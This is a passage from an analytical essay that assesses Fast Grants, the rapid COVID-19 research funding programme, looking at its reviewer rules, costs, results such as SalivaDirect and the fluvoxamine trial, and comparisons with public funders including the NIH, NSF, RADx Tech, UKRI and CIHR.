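Now suppose that the three kinds of project are equally common and that the funder can afford 100 of the proposals that pass. If it requires one supporter, it funds about 50 conventional projects, 35 unusual ones and 15 bad ones. If it requires two, it funds about 73, 24 and 3. Requiring only one therefore adds 11 unusual projects but loses more than 20 conventional ones, so it is the better rule only if a good unusual project is worth more than about twice as much as a good conventional one. Fast Grants was in a similar position. Collison told Piper that the median application was "super strong", so the programme had no shortage of conventional projects to fund. The case for its rule depends on unusual projects being far more valuable than conventional ones when they work.

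Venture capitalists make the same bet. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that major firms need only one enthusiastic partner to make an early-stage investment, but want a majority for later-stage ones. Scientists seem to like the idea too. In an experiment by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), biomedical researchers choosing between projects preferred those on which reviewers disagreed.

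Neither finding shows that the rule leads to better science. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) examines a similar scheme, in which each panel member can use one "golden ticket" to advance a proposal the others would reject. It concludes that the available evidence does not establish whether such overrides improve outcomes.

Fast Grants may also have applied its rule unevenly. According to Piper, each application went to one reviewer when it arrived. If that reviewer could reject it alone, an unusual project might never have reached a colleague who would have strongly supported it.

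Sceptics of rapid grants also worry that hurried reviewers fall back on reputation. The founders wrote that they gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution and had expected to find good work outside the famous universities. To their surprise, a large share of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions. Many of these recipients had little or no other funding when they applied, so the need was real, but reviewers with a few minutes per application could still have favoured familiar names without meaning to. The founders admitted that they had aimed to find promising projects rapidly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness".

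### What already existed

The founders used an existing legal organisation, the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that promotes market-based policy ideas. Mercatus was already a tax-exempt charity, so donors could deduct their gifts. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, Cowen had been its chairman for 22 years, so he needed permission from few other people.

He also ran a grant programme there called Emergent Ventures, which he had started in 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation. In Marginal Revolution's *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures* (2018), he argued that large foundations become timid because a proposal must pass several layers of staff, any of whom can reject it and few of whom gain by backing something risky. His remedy was "a single layer of no", in which one person has the final word on every proposal. He called the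 result a "pop-up foundation", which would give away a fixed sum and then close without having to lay anyone off.

Before the pandemic, Emergent Ventures was a very small operation. In the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, Cowen described its "software" as paper, pen and piles of printed applications in his home. He asked applicants for 1,500 words, consulted a referee when he needed one, and decided. He did not expect the programme to grow tenfold, because it took up so much of his time. In answers to a questionnaire for economists, Cowen said he did not advertise it, to avoid being inundated.

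Fast Grants did advertise, and it received 4,000 biomedical proposals. It had inherited a way of paying grants quickly and a man used to making decisions alone, but one person reading piles of paper could not have handled that many. The founders had to recruit reviewers, and Stripe wrote software to assign applications and track scores.

They also had to raise the money. The donors included Elon Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Collison brothers. The Thistledown Foundation, set up by Tobias Lütke of Shopify and his wife, Fiona McKean, committed $5 million for Canadian researchers. Relatively few organisations contributed, but several individuals gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the founders, relying on what they already knew of Collison and Cowen. Two equally able organisers without a billionaire's contacts or a widely read blog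 would probably have needed much longer than ten days.

Mercatus's overhead was less than 3%, or under $1.5 million on $50 million. After the initial setup, the staff was four people who each worked a few hours a week. The overhead figure leaves out donated work, but the reviewers' time would have added at most $80,000, even at $100 an hour. It also leaves out the applicants' time, which was greater. At half an hour each, 6,000 applications took 3,000 hours, or nearly 12 hours for every grant awarded.

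### The later rounds and the end

The first call produced 127 awards worth about $21 million by June 2020. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* describes a plan for a second call to fund another 80 to 115 projects and give more money to earlier winners who were making progress. The second call opened on 12 July, and this time the founders promised decisions within 14 days. By then many of the obvious projects were under way, and reviewers often had earlier results to examine, so a closer look was worth the delay. The later grants were also larger, averaging roughly $250,000, compared with about $165,000 in the first call.

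Fast Grants then paused applications but kept making some awards as money came in. George Mason University reported nearly $7 million in new donations in *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021). Nearly $4 million of this went to teams at the University of Washington and the California Institute of Technology working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses. That brought the total to more than $54 million. According to Stiffman, all the money had gone out by January 2022.

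The programme therefore ended by spending what it had, much as Cowen's pop-up foundation was supposed to. Emergent Ventures carried on, and Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026) lists new awards for projects including autonomous vehicles in Britain and a biomedical think tank for Mexico. Cowen had told Piper in April 2020 that the world would need to be able to respond to emergencies "time and again". Mercatus could still host another round of rapid grants and pay them out, but somebody would have to recruit reviewers and raise money again.

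## What Fast Grants achieved

In 2021 Collison and Cowen surveyed the scientists they had funded. They wrote in Future that 64% of those who replied said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by "a few months". They did not report how many recipients they asked or how many replied. If only half replied, for example, the true share among all recipients who were asked could be anywhere from 32% to 82% rather than 64%, depending on what the other half would have said.

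The respondents were judging a funder that had given them money and was still making awards. They also couldn't easily know what would have happened without the grant, because they would have kept looking for money elsewhere. The founders had no comparison with rejected applicants, some of whom presumably did their projects anyway. The programme required applicants to be working on the project already, so "would not have happened" must often have meant that the work would have stayed small or stopped early.

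The founders were also cautious about the 64%. They thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually. Their best estimate was that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner. They admitted that Fast Grants did not change the vaccine timeline, which they considered clearly the most important part of the response.

A six-month speed-up is plausible for some projects but looks high as a typical figure. The Audacious Project, which helped fund the second call, put the usual wait for research money at six to nine months or longer, and in 2020 it predicted that Fast Grants would speed up projects by as much as that. A project gains the full six months only if a lack of money would have held it up for that whole time.

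The survey also included questions about science funding in general. Of the respondents, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing grants freely. The founders took this as evidence against the methods of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But all the respondents had applied to a fund that promised few restrictions, and their answers do not show that freer spending would produce better science.

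The founders also counted about 356 papers that credited Fast Grants by mid-2021, or 1.4 per grant. Scientists usually thank every funder they have, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence of what a grant made possible. One paper the founders singled out, from Nevan Krogan's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), mapped the interactions between the virus's proteins and human ones. Its abstract, which Fast Grants reproduces on its website, gives a figure of 2.3 million infections worldwide, a total reached around 19 April 2020. Cowen had announced the first awards on 16 April, so Krogan's team must have done nearly all of that work before any money arrived.

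### SalivaDirect

In the spring of 2020, laboratories were short of nasal swabs and of the kits used to extract a virus's genetic material for PCR testing. A team at Yale developed SalivaDirect, a test that needed neither. The patient spits into a sterile container, a technician adds an enzyme and heats the sample to 95°C for five minutes, and the sample then goes into the PCR machine. *Scalable solutions for global health* (2024), by team members Wyllie, Choate and colleagues, puts the cost of materials at $1.21 to $4.39 per test.

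In the Yale team's own study, its saliva test, SalivaDirect, agreed with swab tests on 94% of positive results. Later comparisons mostly came close to this. In the 517 pairs of samples compared in *Saliva as alternative to naso-oropharyngeal swab for SARS-CoV-2 detection by RT-qPCR*, SalivaDirect detected 137 of the 150 infections found by swabs and was positive for 4 of the 367 people with negative swabs. *Concordance between PCR-based extraction-free saliva and nasopharyngeal swabs* (De Santi, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) reported 94.3% sensitivity (the share of infections detected) among 308 people. The lowest result, about 85% agreement on positives, came from a related test in *Clinical Performance of Direct RT-PCR Testing of Raw Saliva*. Swabs also miss infections, so not every disagreement was an error by the saliva test.

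Wyllie and colleagues also cite a false-result rate below 0.01% in routine use. That figure covers only the errors that laboratories reported. Laboratories rarely learn that they have missed an infection, so the paired comparisons are much better evidence.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised SalivaDirect in August 2020, four months after Fast Grants opened. It was the fifth saliva test the agency had authorised, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, so Americans would have had saliva testing without it. SalivaDirect improved on earlier tests because laboratories could run it with equipment and chemicals they already had. The FDA also let Yale decide which qualified laboratories could use the method, something the agency had never done before.

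More than 200 laboratories joined the network, and by May 2024 they had recorded over 6.5 million tests, about one for every 50 Americans. The network could process 133,000 tests a day, so at full capacity it could have run those four years of tests in about seven weeks.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Fast Grants. The founders wrote that the researchers could not get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion. George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020) suggests that the test might not have been possible without the grant, but also notes that the National Basketball Association and its players' union contributed. George Mason is home to the Mercatus Center, so it had an interest in the story.

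After receiving money, the researchers still had to wait for the regulator. SalivaDirect was not yet authorised when Yale planned its testing for students returning that autumn, and the university chose nasal swabs instead, according to Yale Daily News' *FDA authorizes SalivaDirect for pooled COVID-19 testing*.

### The TOGETHER trial and fluvoxamine

The largest Fast Grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, who co-led the TOGETHER trial in Brazil. TOGETHER was a platform trial, in which researchers test several treatments under one set of procedures and can add or drop a treatment without starting again. Mills told Borthwick that a traditional funder would not have supported the trial, and that quick funding had helped the team start recruiting patients.

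The trial was cheap, at less than $2,000 per enrolled patient. In The Hospitalist's *Antidepressant may cut COVID-19-related hospitalization*, Mills put the total budget at under $8 million for screening more than 12,000 people and enrolling 4,000 to test nine treatments. Fast Grants and the Rainwater Charitable Foundation funded it.

The best-known result concerned fluvoxamine, an inexpensive antidepressant. According to *Overview of the potential use of fluvoxamine for COVID-19 and long COVID*, an American trial with 152 patients produced an encouraging result in November 2020, but the same researchers stopped their follow-up trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

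TOGETHER's researchers gave 741 patients 100 milligrams of fluvoxamine twice a day for ten days and 756 others a placebo. CIDRAP's *Antidepressant cuts COVID-19 hospital cases 30% to 65%* reports that the study ran from January to August 2021 and that most patients were unvaccinated. Every patient had at least one condition that raised their risk. The researchers counted everyone who, within 28 days, spent more than six hours in a COVID-19 emergency unit or went to a specialist hospital.

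This happened to 79 patients on fluvoxamine (10.7%) and 119 on placebo (15.7%), a reduction of 32%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 48%. Doctors would have had to treat about 20 such patients to prevent this in one. *Fluvoxamine for the Early Treatment of COVID-19* reports a smaller reduction in hospital admissions alone, 21%, with an interval that includes no effect. The founders had written in 2021 that an interim analysis of one of their trials, almost certainly this one, suggested about a 40% cut in hospitalisation.

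There were 17 deaths on fluvoxamine and 25 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among patients who took their pills as directed, there was 1 death on fluvoxamine and 12 on placebo. But patients who are getting worse may stop taking pills, so random assignment no longer ensures that these two groups are comparable.

In May 2022 the FDA refused to authorise fluvoxamine for COVID-19, objecting that the result depended mainly on emergency visits of more than six hours (Healio, *FDA declines request for fluvoxamine to be used as COVID-19 treatment*, 2022). David Boulware, a physician at the University of Minnesota, told Reuters that the agency had held fluvoxamine to a different standard from large companies' drugs (Leo and Erman, *FDA declines to authorize common antidepressant as COVID treatment*, 2022). Even if he was right about the inconsistency, the FDA's doubt was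 reasonable, because a six-hour stay can result from a crowded emergency unit as well as from serious illness.

Later trials weakened the case for fluvoxamine. ACTIV-6, an American platform trial, first tested 50 milligrams twice a day (McCarthy 2022, *Results from ACTIV-6*) and then tested TOGETHER's dose. Neither dose sped up recovery. The table compares TOGETHER's main result with the more serious events in ACTIV-6, using figures from *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment*.

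| Trial | Daily dose | Events on fluvoxamine | Events on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER | 200 mg | 79 of 741 (10.7%) | 119 of 756 (15.7%) |
| ACTIV-6, low dose | 100 mg | about 4% | about 4% |
| ACTIV-6, high dose | 200 mg | 14 of 589 (2.4%) | 21 of 586 (3.6%) |

The trials counted different events, so their rates are not directly comparable. The relative reduction at the higher dose in ACTIV-6 is about a third, as in TOGETHER. But with only 35 events, a 95% interval runs from a reduction of roughly two-thirds to an increase of almost 30%. Even if the benefit is real, doctors would have had to treat over 80 of these patients to prevent an event in one of them.

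A third trial, COVID-OUT, tested fluvoxamine, metformin and ivermectin. In August 2022 its researchers reported that none prevented low blood oxygen, emergency visits, hospitalisation or death (Offord, in *What's the Evidence for Fluvoxamine in COVID-19?*). TOGETHER's funders also helped pay for COVID-OUT, according to The Hospitalist's *'A $10 medicine'*, so they deserve some credit for a result that went against their best-known success.

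Reviews that pool the trials disagree. *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration* combined six of them and found no significant benefit (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.11). *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19* favoured the drug, especially at doses of 200 milligrams a day or more. TOGETHER made up 45% of the weight in the first review, so pooling is only a limited check on TOGETHER's result. *Healing Treatments in COVID-19 Patients* notes that the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised doctors to use fluvoxamine for COVID-19 only in trials. The drug may still have a modest benefit for unvaccinated, high-risk patients, but that would be much less than the interim result suggested.

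Fast Grants paid for a large randomised trial, but many of its other drug trials never started because ethics boards were slow to approve them. A sound trial is useful even if the drug doesn't work, because doctors need to know which drugs to stop prescribing.

### Sequencing and Addgene

When new variants spread in late 2020, the United States was sequencing few virus samples quickly enough to track them. Fast Grants paid several laboratories to sequence more. The founders wrote that this "helped enable roughly a sixfold increase" in American surveillance sequencing around the turn of the year.

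They did not give the number of samples before or after, or say how much of the increase came from the laboratories they funded. A sixfold rise from a hypothetical 500 samples a week would add 2,500 a week, which a handful of good laboratories might manage, but the same rise from 5,000 would add 25,000 and take a much larger effort. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was also expanding its sequencing in those months, partly by paying commercial laboratories.

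The founders' more modest claim is easier to believe. They said they had funded laboratories in various regions to track variants before other funders stepped in. If so, the grants provided information about variants weeks or months earlier. Its value depended on what health officials did with it, and the founders gave no example of a decision that it changed.

Fast Grants also funded Addgene, a nonprofit supplier of biological materials that coronavirus researchers relied on. According to Fast Grants' founders, Addgene was critically short of money after laboratories shut down in 2020, and the grant helped to keep it running. Such a grant could matter more than one for any single experiment, because an interruption at Addgene could have delayed many laboratories at once. But the founders' account is the only evidence that Addgene was in danger, and a well-known supplier might have found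 money elsewhere.

Some grants helped scientists win larger ones. John Bell in Ottawa used his to gather early results that led to a major award from Canada's public health research agency. His vaccine produced a strong immune response in mice and monkeys, but he published those results in December 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations. He also credited the project with a biosensor that researchers in several countries used to screen drugs. The founders acknowledged that many other grants appeared to have produced nothing useful, which is normal for research and may even be a sign that the program took enough risk.

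### Criticisms and replies

Much of the money went to famous universities. Of the about 110 recipients on the list Fast Grants published in August 2020, 27 worked at Stanford, Berkeley or UCSF, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Konermann, who directed the reviewers, was at Stanford, and Hsu was at Berkeley.

The founders replied that these scientists needed the money. Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals. This answers the complaint that the grants were unnecessary, but it does not show that the reviewers were fair to everyone else, because scientists at less famous places may have needed the money just as much. To check for bias, an outsider would need to know how many applications came from each university and how reviewers scored them.

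Hsu himself is on the list, for work on biological markers of COVID-19. It may have been a good project, but the programme's published rules do not mention conflicts of interest. A public agency would normally have to show that it had kept him out of the decision.

A broader objection is that rich donors should not set priorities for science that serves the public. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), the sociologist David Peterson called massive grants to individuals potentially "deeply problematic" and said some scientists thought the donors knew too little about how different fields work. The objection has limited force against Fast Grants, because scientists proposed the projects, other scientists reviewed them, and the programme spent in total about a thousandth of what the NIH spends in a year. It has more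 force against permanent institutions with larger budgets, such as the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that Collison, Konermann and Hsu helped start in 2021 with pledges of $650 million.

The same article also questions how original such programmes are, because the National Science Foundation had been making rapid grants without outside review since 1990. This weakens the case that speed required a new institution, though it does not make Fast Grants less useful to the people it funded.

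Critics have also argued that rapid awards leave too little time for peer review. The founders doubted that more time would have changed many decisions. They could have tested this by having a second panel, unaware of the original decisions, spend several hours on each of a random sample of applications. If the second panel chose mostly the same projects, more time would have made little difference. If it chose different ones, someone would still need to determine which panel had chosen better, since slower reviewers also disagree with one another.

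Funding a poor project usually did little harm. A weak laboratory project wasted about $190,000 on average, and journals could still reject the resulting paper. Poor drug trials can do more damage, because they enroll patients whom better trials need, and doctors may act on a misleading result.

### What a fair test would look like

The founders said in 2021 that they planned a closer look at the projects, but no independent evaluation of Fast Grants appears to have come out by late 2026. Public funders have done better. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, commissioned a review of how it ran its COVID-19 programme. It then commissioned Technopolis' *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (2023), which assessed the results and what helped or hindered them. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, itself a recipient, told Stiffman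 that many attempts to improve science begin with good ideas and good intentions "but without good evidence" about whether they work.

A fair test of Fast Grants would compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Funded applicants probably had better projects to begin with, so comparing them with all rejected applicants would overstate the programme's effect. Applicants with almost the same score should be much more alike, so if those just above the line do clearly better, the grant is the likely reason. An evaluator could compare how soon they posted results, whether they finished the project and whether they found other funding.

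Suppose an evaluator took 100 applicants on each side of the funding cutoff, and 65% of the funded group posted results within six months, compared with 45% of the unfunded group. If the grants made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about once in 200 times. A ten-point gap could appear by chance about once in six times, so the test would miss a modest effect.

Comparing applicants who received grants with those who did not would be nearly useless for measuring the effect on breakthroughs. If grants raised the chance of a major result from 1% to 2%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and Fast Grants made fewer than 300 awards. This is a problem for the programme's defenders, because its selection rule makes most sense if a few exceptional projects produce most of the value.

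Fast Grants also had no strict score cutoff for funding. One enthusiastic reviewer could be enough to win a grant, and Cowen made the final decisions, so some applicants with high average scores were rejected while others with lower scores were funded. An evaluator could allow for this by measuring how sharply the chance of a grant rose with the score, but the estimate of the grants' effect would be less precise. In a future round, the funder could instead hold a lottery among borderline proposals. Fast Grants had so many strong applications that choosing some winners by lot would probably not have made the funded projects much worse.

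Neither method separates the value of speed from the value of money. An applicant who gets $200,000 in a week will probably do more than one who gets nothing, but so will one who gets it after six months. To isolate speed, the funder would have to promise the same sum to two similar groups and pay one of them later, which would be hard to justify during a pandemic. An evaluator could instead compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed a Fast Grant and later received a similar sum from a public agency. Those applicants would be a select group, since the agency had also chosen them, but the comparison would come closer to showing the value of speed.

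## Public research funders under the same pressure

The founders of Fast Grants modelled it on a government body, the National Defense Research Committee, so government can't be inherently slow. Vannevar Bush took a one-page proposal for the committee to President Roosevelt in June 1940, and Roosevelt approved it. The committee first met on 2 July, with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt placed it inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. By mid-1946 OSRD had spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

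### How the wartime office worked

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the committee chose its projects. In the summer of 1940 it surveyed universities about their staff, facilities and current research, and officials relied on the resulting list throughout the war. Civilian specialists met military officers to learn what the armed forces needed, then drew up a plan with a budget, a timetable and possible contractors. The committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot.

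Scientists usually started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. MIT began its radar research on 10 November 1940, several months before its contract was final. Contracts specified a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the scientists. Many contracts ran for about six months, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development extended them if the work was going well. This made quick decisions less risky, because a bad choice cost about six months of funding rather than several years.

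OSRD's medical committee, by contrast, invited proposals from laboratories and sent them to more than thirty panels of outside experts, who gave each one a letter grade. The committee usually followed their advice. After the war, the NIH took over the committee's remaining contracts and its system of peer review. The outside review that critics blamed for the NIH's slowness in 2020 therefore came from OSRD, whose speed they admired.

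Gross and Sampat warn that the people who ran OSRD wanted to promote their views on postwar science policy, so their accounts need careful reading. The MIT dates are better evidence than Bush's memory of one-week reviews.

OSRD also had advantages that few funders will ever have. Its budget was practically unlimited, Bush could go directly to the president, and its main customer, the military, could explain what it needed. But its speed made it less fair and less accountable. Ten universities received over 60% of the money, and MIT alone received 23%. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes complaints from Senator Harley Kilgore that OSRD favoured elite institutions its leaders already knew, and so missed useful ideas. Others protested that a small group of scientists had bypassed the proper channels to get money and authority. Bush agreed,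 writing in his memoirs, "That, in fact, is exactly what it was." He thought there had been no other way to start quickly on a large enough scale.

Fast research money was not always the deciding factor. Penicillin's bottleneck was production, and drug companies paid for much of the early work on it themselves. OSRD persuaded reluctant firms to take part, passed information between them and negotiated antitrust waivers. It also paid for research on synthesizing penicillin, which failed during the war.

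Gross and Sampat conclude that OSRD could move fast partly because it was new and had little red tape. They suggest that governments build crisis procedures into existing agencies or keep a special agency to activate in an emergency. They considered Fast Grants "extremely useful" in 2020, when the NIH was slow to change direction. But they think the American response needed a central body to look for gaps in the research, as OSRD had done. Fast Grants did not do this either, since it chose among the proposals scientists sent in.

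### The NIH and the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly funds research outside medicine and has about a fifth of the NIH's budget, but in 2020 it made more than 800 pandemic-related grants, worth $140 million. According to *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), an essay from IFP, a think tank that favours faster science funding, the NSF's grants peaked in May and the NIH's in September, although the NIH had been accepting proposals since February.

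IFP attributes the gap mainly to a difference in law. Congress requires the NIH to use outside peer review for most of its funding decisions, but allows NSF staff to approve certain small grants themselves. These include RAPID grants, up to about $200,000 for urgent research, and EAGER grants, up to about $300,000 for untested ideas. Both usually reach scientists in less than a month, while a typical federal grant takes 9 to 12 months to review. Almost all of the NSF's pandemic grants in 2020 came through these two programmes. The NSF had used RAPID in earlier emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina, so it did not have to invent a procedure.

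The comparison is a little unfair to the NIH. Its spending peaks every September, the last month of the federal fiscal year, and IFP found much the same pattern in 2019. IFP reasonably takes this as a sign of rigidity, but the month in which grants peaked does not show how long any applicant waited. The NIH also made much larger grants, averaging about $2 million against about $175,000 at the NSF, and few people would want one official to approve grants of that size with as little scrutiny.

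The NIH could also avoid outside peer review by supplementing existing grants, and Gross and Sampat note that it gave priority to these one-year supplements. But *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says that repurposing existing grants reportedly took several months. If so, the legal requirement for peer review explains only part of the delay, and IFP accepts that it was probably not the only cause. Supplements also did not help scientists who had no NIH grant.

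The most widely quoted figure for the NIH's speed is an average of 151 days, from *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021), a study of 1,108 grants. The figure covers the time from the NIH's announcement of a funding opportunity to the date of the award notice, so it includes the time scientists spent preparing their applications. Someone who applied 90 days after an announcement and received an award on day 151 waited 61 days. The figure excludes the time the NIH spent writing the announcement. Fast Grants' 48 hours ran from the application to the decision, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

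The same study found that only two of the 1,108 grants were for research on how well face masks work, six were on social distancing, and two were on transmission in schools. Governments were making decisions about all of these every week. Faster review would not have filled these gaps, because an agency that waits for scientists to propose projects can fund little research on a topic if few of them apply to study it. OSRD's weapons committee would have written the question itself and looked for somebody to answer it.

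### RADx Tech

The NIH was much faster when it funded COVID-19 tests. In April 2020 it started Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) with $1.5 billion from Congress. One part, RADx Tech, helped companies and laboratories bring new tests to market. Applicants were not in the room when the main panel discussed their projects, so it is misleading to compare RADx Tech, as people did, to *Shark Tank*, the television show in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

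*RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels* (Tessier, Dempsey et al., 2021) describes the review process. A panel of eight, six of them from outside the NIH, read every application, usually within a day or two. The NIH decided whether to take a project further an average of nine days after submission. A team of experts then spent about two weeks working with the applicant in a "deep dive", checking the application's claims and improving the plan. A panel of 19 heard the team's findings and voted on a recommendation, and the NIH made the final decision. The whole process took 35 days on average. Of 703 applications, 138 reached a deep dive and 60 received further funding.

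The deep dives helped reviewers notice when applicants exaggerated their progress. In *The RADx Tech Deep Dive and Work Package 1 Process*, Dempsey, Tessier and colleagues (2021) report that applicants with little commercial experience often greatly overestimated how far along they were. A reviewer with only a written proposal might not have found this out until much later.

Members of the first panel sometimes spent more than 40 hours a week on the review for several weeks in a row. Each deep dive took up to 100 hours of the experts' time and cost about $40,000, of which $25,000 went to the applicant. The 138 deep dives cost about $5.5 million in total, or $92,000 per funded project, nearly half the size of an average Fast Grant. Applicants reported spending an average of 53 hours on the application, which comes to over 600 hours per funded project, compared with about 12 for Fast Grants.

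RADx Tech therefore shows that outside review can be fast if the reviewers treat it as their main job, but the programme may be hard to repeat. Dempsey and colleagues say that almost everyone they asked to join the deep-dive teams agreed, partly because the economic slump had left skilled people available and many of the senior ones were retired or independent consultants. The programme also covered only one kind of product and relied on a network that already had years of experience helping to bring medical inventions to market.

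| Programme | Who reviewed applications | Average award | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 20 recruited scientists | about $190,000 | promised 48 hours, then 14 days in the second call |
| NSF pandemic grants, 2020 | mostly NSF staff | about $175,000 | usually under a month |
| RADx Tech | two panels, mostly from outside the NIH | varied by stage | 35 days from application to final decision |
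| NIH COVID-19 grants, 2020 | outside panels, except for supplements | about $2 million | 151 days from announcement to award |

It is less clear how much RADx Tech changed. Tessier and colleagues, who helped to run it, calculate that it prevented 13 to 24 years of delay. That total adds up the delays for 60 projects that would have run side by side, so the average saving was roughly three to five months per project. IFP credits the programme with helping to double American test production around the end of 2020, but manufacturers already had good commercial reasons to expand. The FAS memo called for a government audit because nobody had yet assessed the programme's overall impact.

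### The British and Canadian calls

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funded 1,194 COVID-19 awards worth £501 million. For 376 of these, worth more than £147 million, it let scientists redirect money they already had. The American virologists who spoke to Collison and Cowen in March 2020 were waiting for permission to do the same.

New applications were harder to handle. UKRI hoped to decide on them within two to six weeks, but it received a great many, including weak and out-of-scope ones, and did not always meet that target. Because the forms were shorter, its staff also often had to ask applicants for missing information. In the impact evaluation that UKRI commissioned, Technopolis found that the process still ran much faster than normal, but about a quarter of the award holders it surveyed said delays before or after the decision had been a major obstacle.

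The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) dealt with the volume by recruiting far more reviewers. *COVID-19 May 2020 Rapid Research Funding Opportunity Results* (2020) reports that the call drew 1,488 applications. CIHR used 926 reviewers and assigned four to each application, so a typical reviewer read only six or seven. They reviewed the applications online in one stage. CIHR made 140 grants worth a total of C$111 million, and trimmed the larger ones by 15.5% to fund more projects.

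CIHR was less open to unusual ideas than Fast Grants. It ranked proposals by their average score, and reviewers discussed a disagreement only if at least two had scored the proposal above the likely cut-off. A proposal that only one of four reviewers scored that highly would not have qualified for discussion, but Fast Grants might have funded it.

Technopolis was generally positive about the British awards. Of the award holders it surveyed, 70% said they had achieved results faster than in earlier projects, and papers from the programme had more citations than other British COVID-19 research. The survey has some of the same weaknesses as Fast Grants' own, because the respondents had received the money. The citations are more objective, but UKRI chose strong teams working on prominent questions, so their papers would probably have been well cited anyway.

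The evaluators also tried to estimate value for money. They put the benefit of reopening the economy and schools sooner at more than £1.7 trillion and assumed that UKRI's research was responsible for 1% of it, or £17 billion. Even 0.1% would be about five times the roughly £350 million UKRI spent on new awards. Both percentages are assumptions, and almost any assumption gives a favourable answer, because the spending breaks even if research accounts for just 0.02% of the benefit. Technopolis acknowledged that the method had limitations and that nobody had yet determined the harm done by lockdowns, which UKRI's research had also informed.

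Its findings about what made speed possible are more useful. Nearly all the awards in its case studies had benefited from earlier UKRI funding, and scientists started quickly when they already knew the officials or companies that would use their results. An evaluation in British Columbia reached a similar conclusion. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that many people involved thought rapid funding for established institutions and researchers had contributed most to the province's success. Both evaluations are evidence for the value of general capacity, and they suggest that rapid grants work best where research is already well funded.

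### Did faster review lower quality?

There is little evidence that slow review raises quality. The FAS memo cites a 2007 review that found no studies directly testing whether peer review of grants improves the resulting science, and says that a 2018 review found a similar lack of evidence. Some later studies found that projects with better NIH review scores had somewhat more impact. This suggests that reviewers can recognise good work, but it doesn't show that they need nine months to do so. The memo also reports that shortening applications has hardly any effect on which ones win.

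IFP points to successes among the NSF's RAPID grants, including the Johns Hopkins dashboard that tracked cases worldwide. It admits that such examples prove little. Anyone could compile a similar list for the NIH, whose earlier research contributed to Moderna's vaccine.

Counting papers is not much better, partly because counts don't measure quality. *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic* found 14,654 papers from 2,401 NIH grants, or about six per grant, compared with 1.4 for Fast Grants by mid-2021. But the average NIH grant was about nine times larger, so Fast Grants produced more papers per dollar, even though its scientists had less time to publish.

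IFP's best argument is that a crisis changes how much project quality is worth giving up for speed, so a rule that was sensible in 2019 can be harmful in 2020. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a research result loses 10% of its remaining value with every month of delay. After six months it is worth 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its immediate value. A funder that decides immediately then does better than one that takes six months, as long as its projects are on average more than 53% as good. In normal times the loss might be only 0.5% a month. A six-month delay would then reduce the value by about 3%, and careful review would be worthwhile if it improved the projects by slightly more than that.

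IFP goes further, arguing that only the biggest successes matter in a crisis, so funders should worry less about weak projects. As with Fast Grants, that approach is safer for laboratory work than for drug trials. Public funders were most willing to skip outside review when grants were small. The Dutch research council, for example, skipped it for data-collection grants of up to €50,000, and within four days of opening the call it had enough applications to use up the budget.

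### What has changed since

The most useful change to the NIH's rules came in 2020, when all of its institutes became able to use "other transaction authority", a flexible kind of agreement outside the normal grant rules, with the NIH director's approval. The NIH used it for its COVID-19 programmes, but according to the FAS memo, many institutes had yet to try it. The NIH has also simplified its review criteria, starting with applications due in January 2025, but it has kept both stages of review.

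Larger reforms have mostly been recommendations. IFP wants Congress to let the NIH approve small emergency grants internally, as the NSF does. Technopolis advised UKRI to consider a permanent emergency programme and to upgrade its computer systems so that it could open a call within days instead of weeks. The FAS memo proposes that review panels for the NIH's small exploratory grants meet online every month or two instead of three times a year. It estimates that this would cut the wait from at least nine months to two or three.

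The memo suggests that each NIH institute spend at least 1% of its budget on faster programmes, which would not need a new law. For the National Institute on Aging alone, that would have been $40 million in 2022, nearly as much as Fast Grants gave away in total.

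## Clinical trials: RECOVERY and the many small studies

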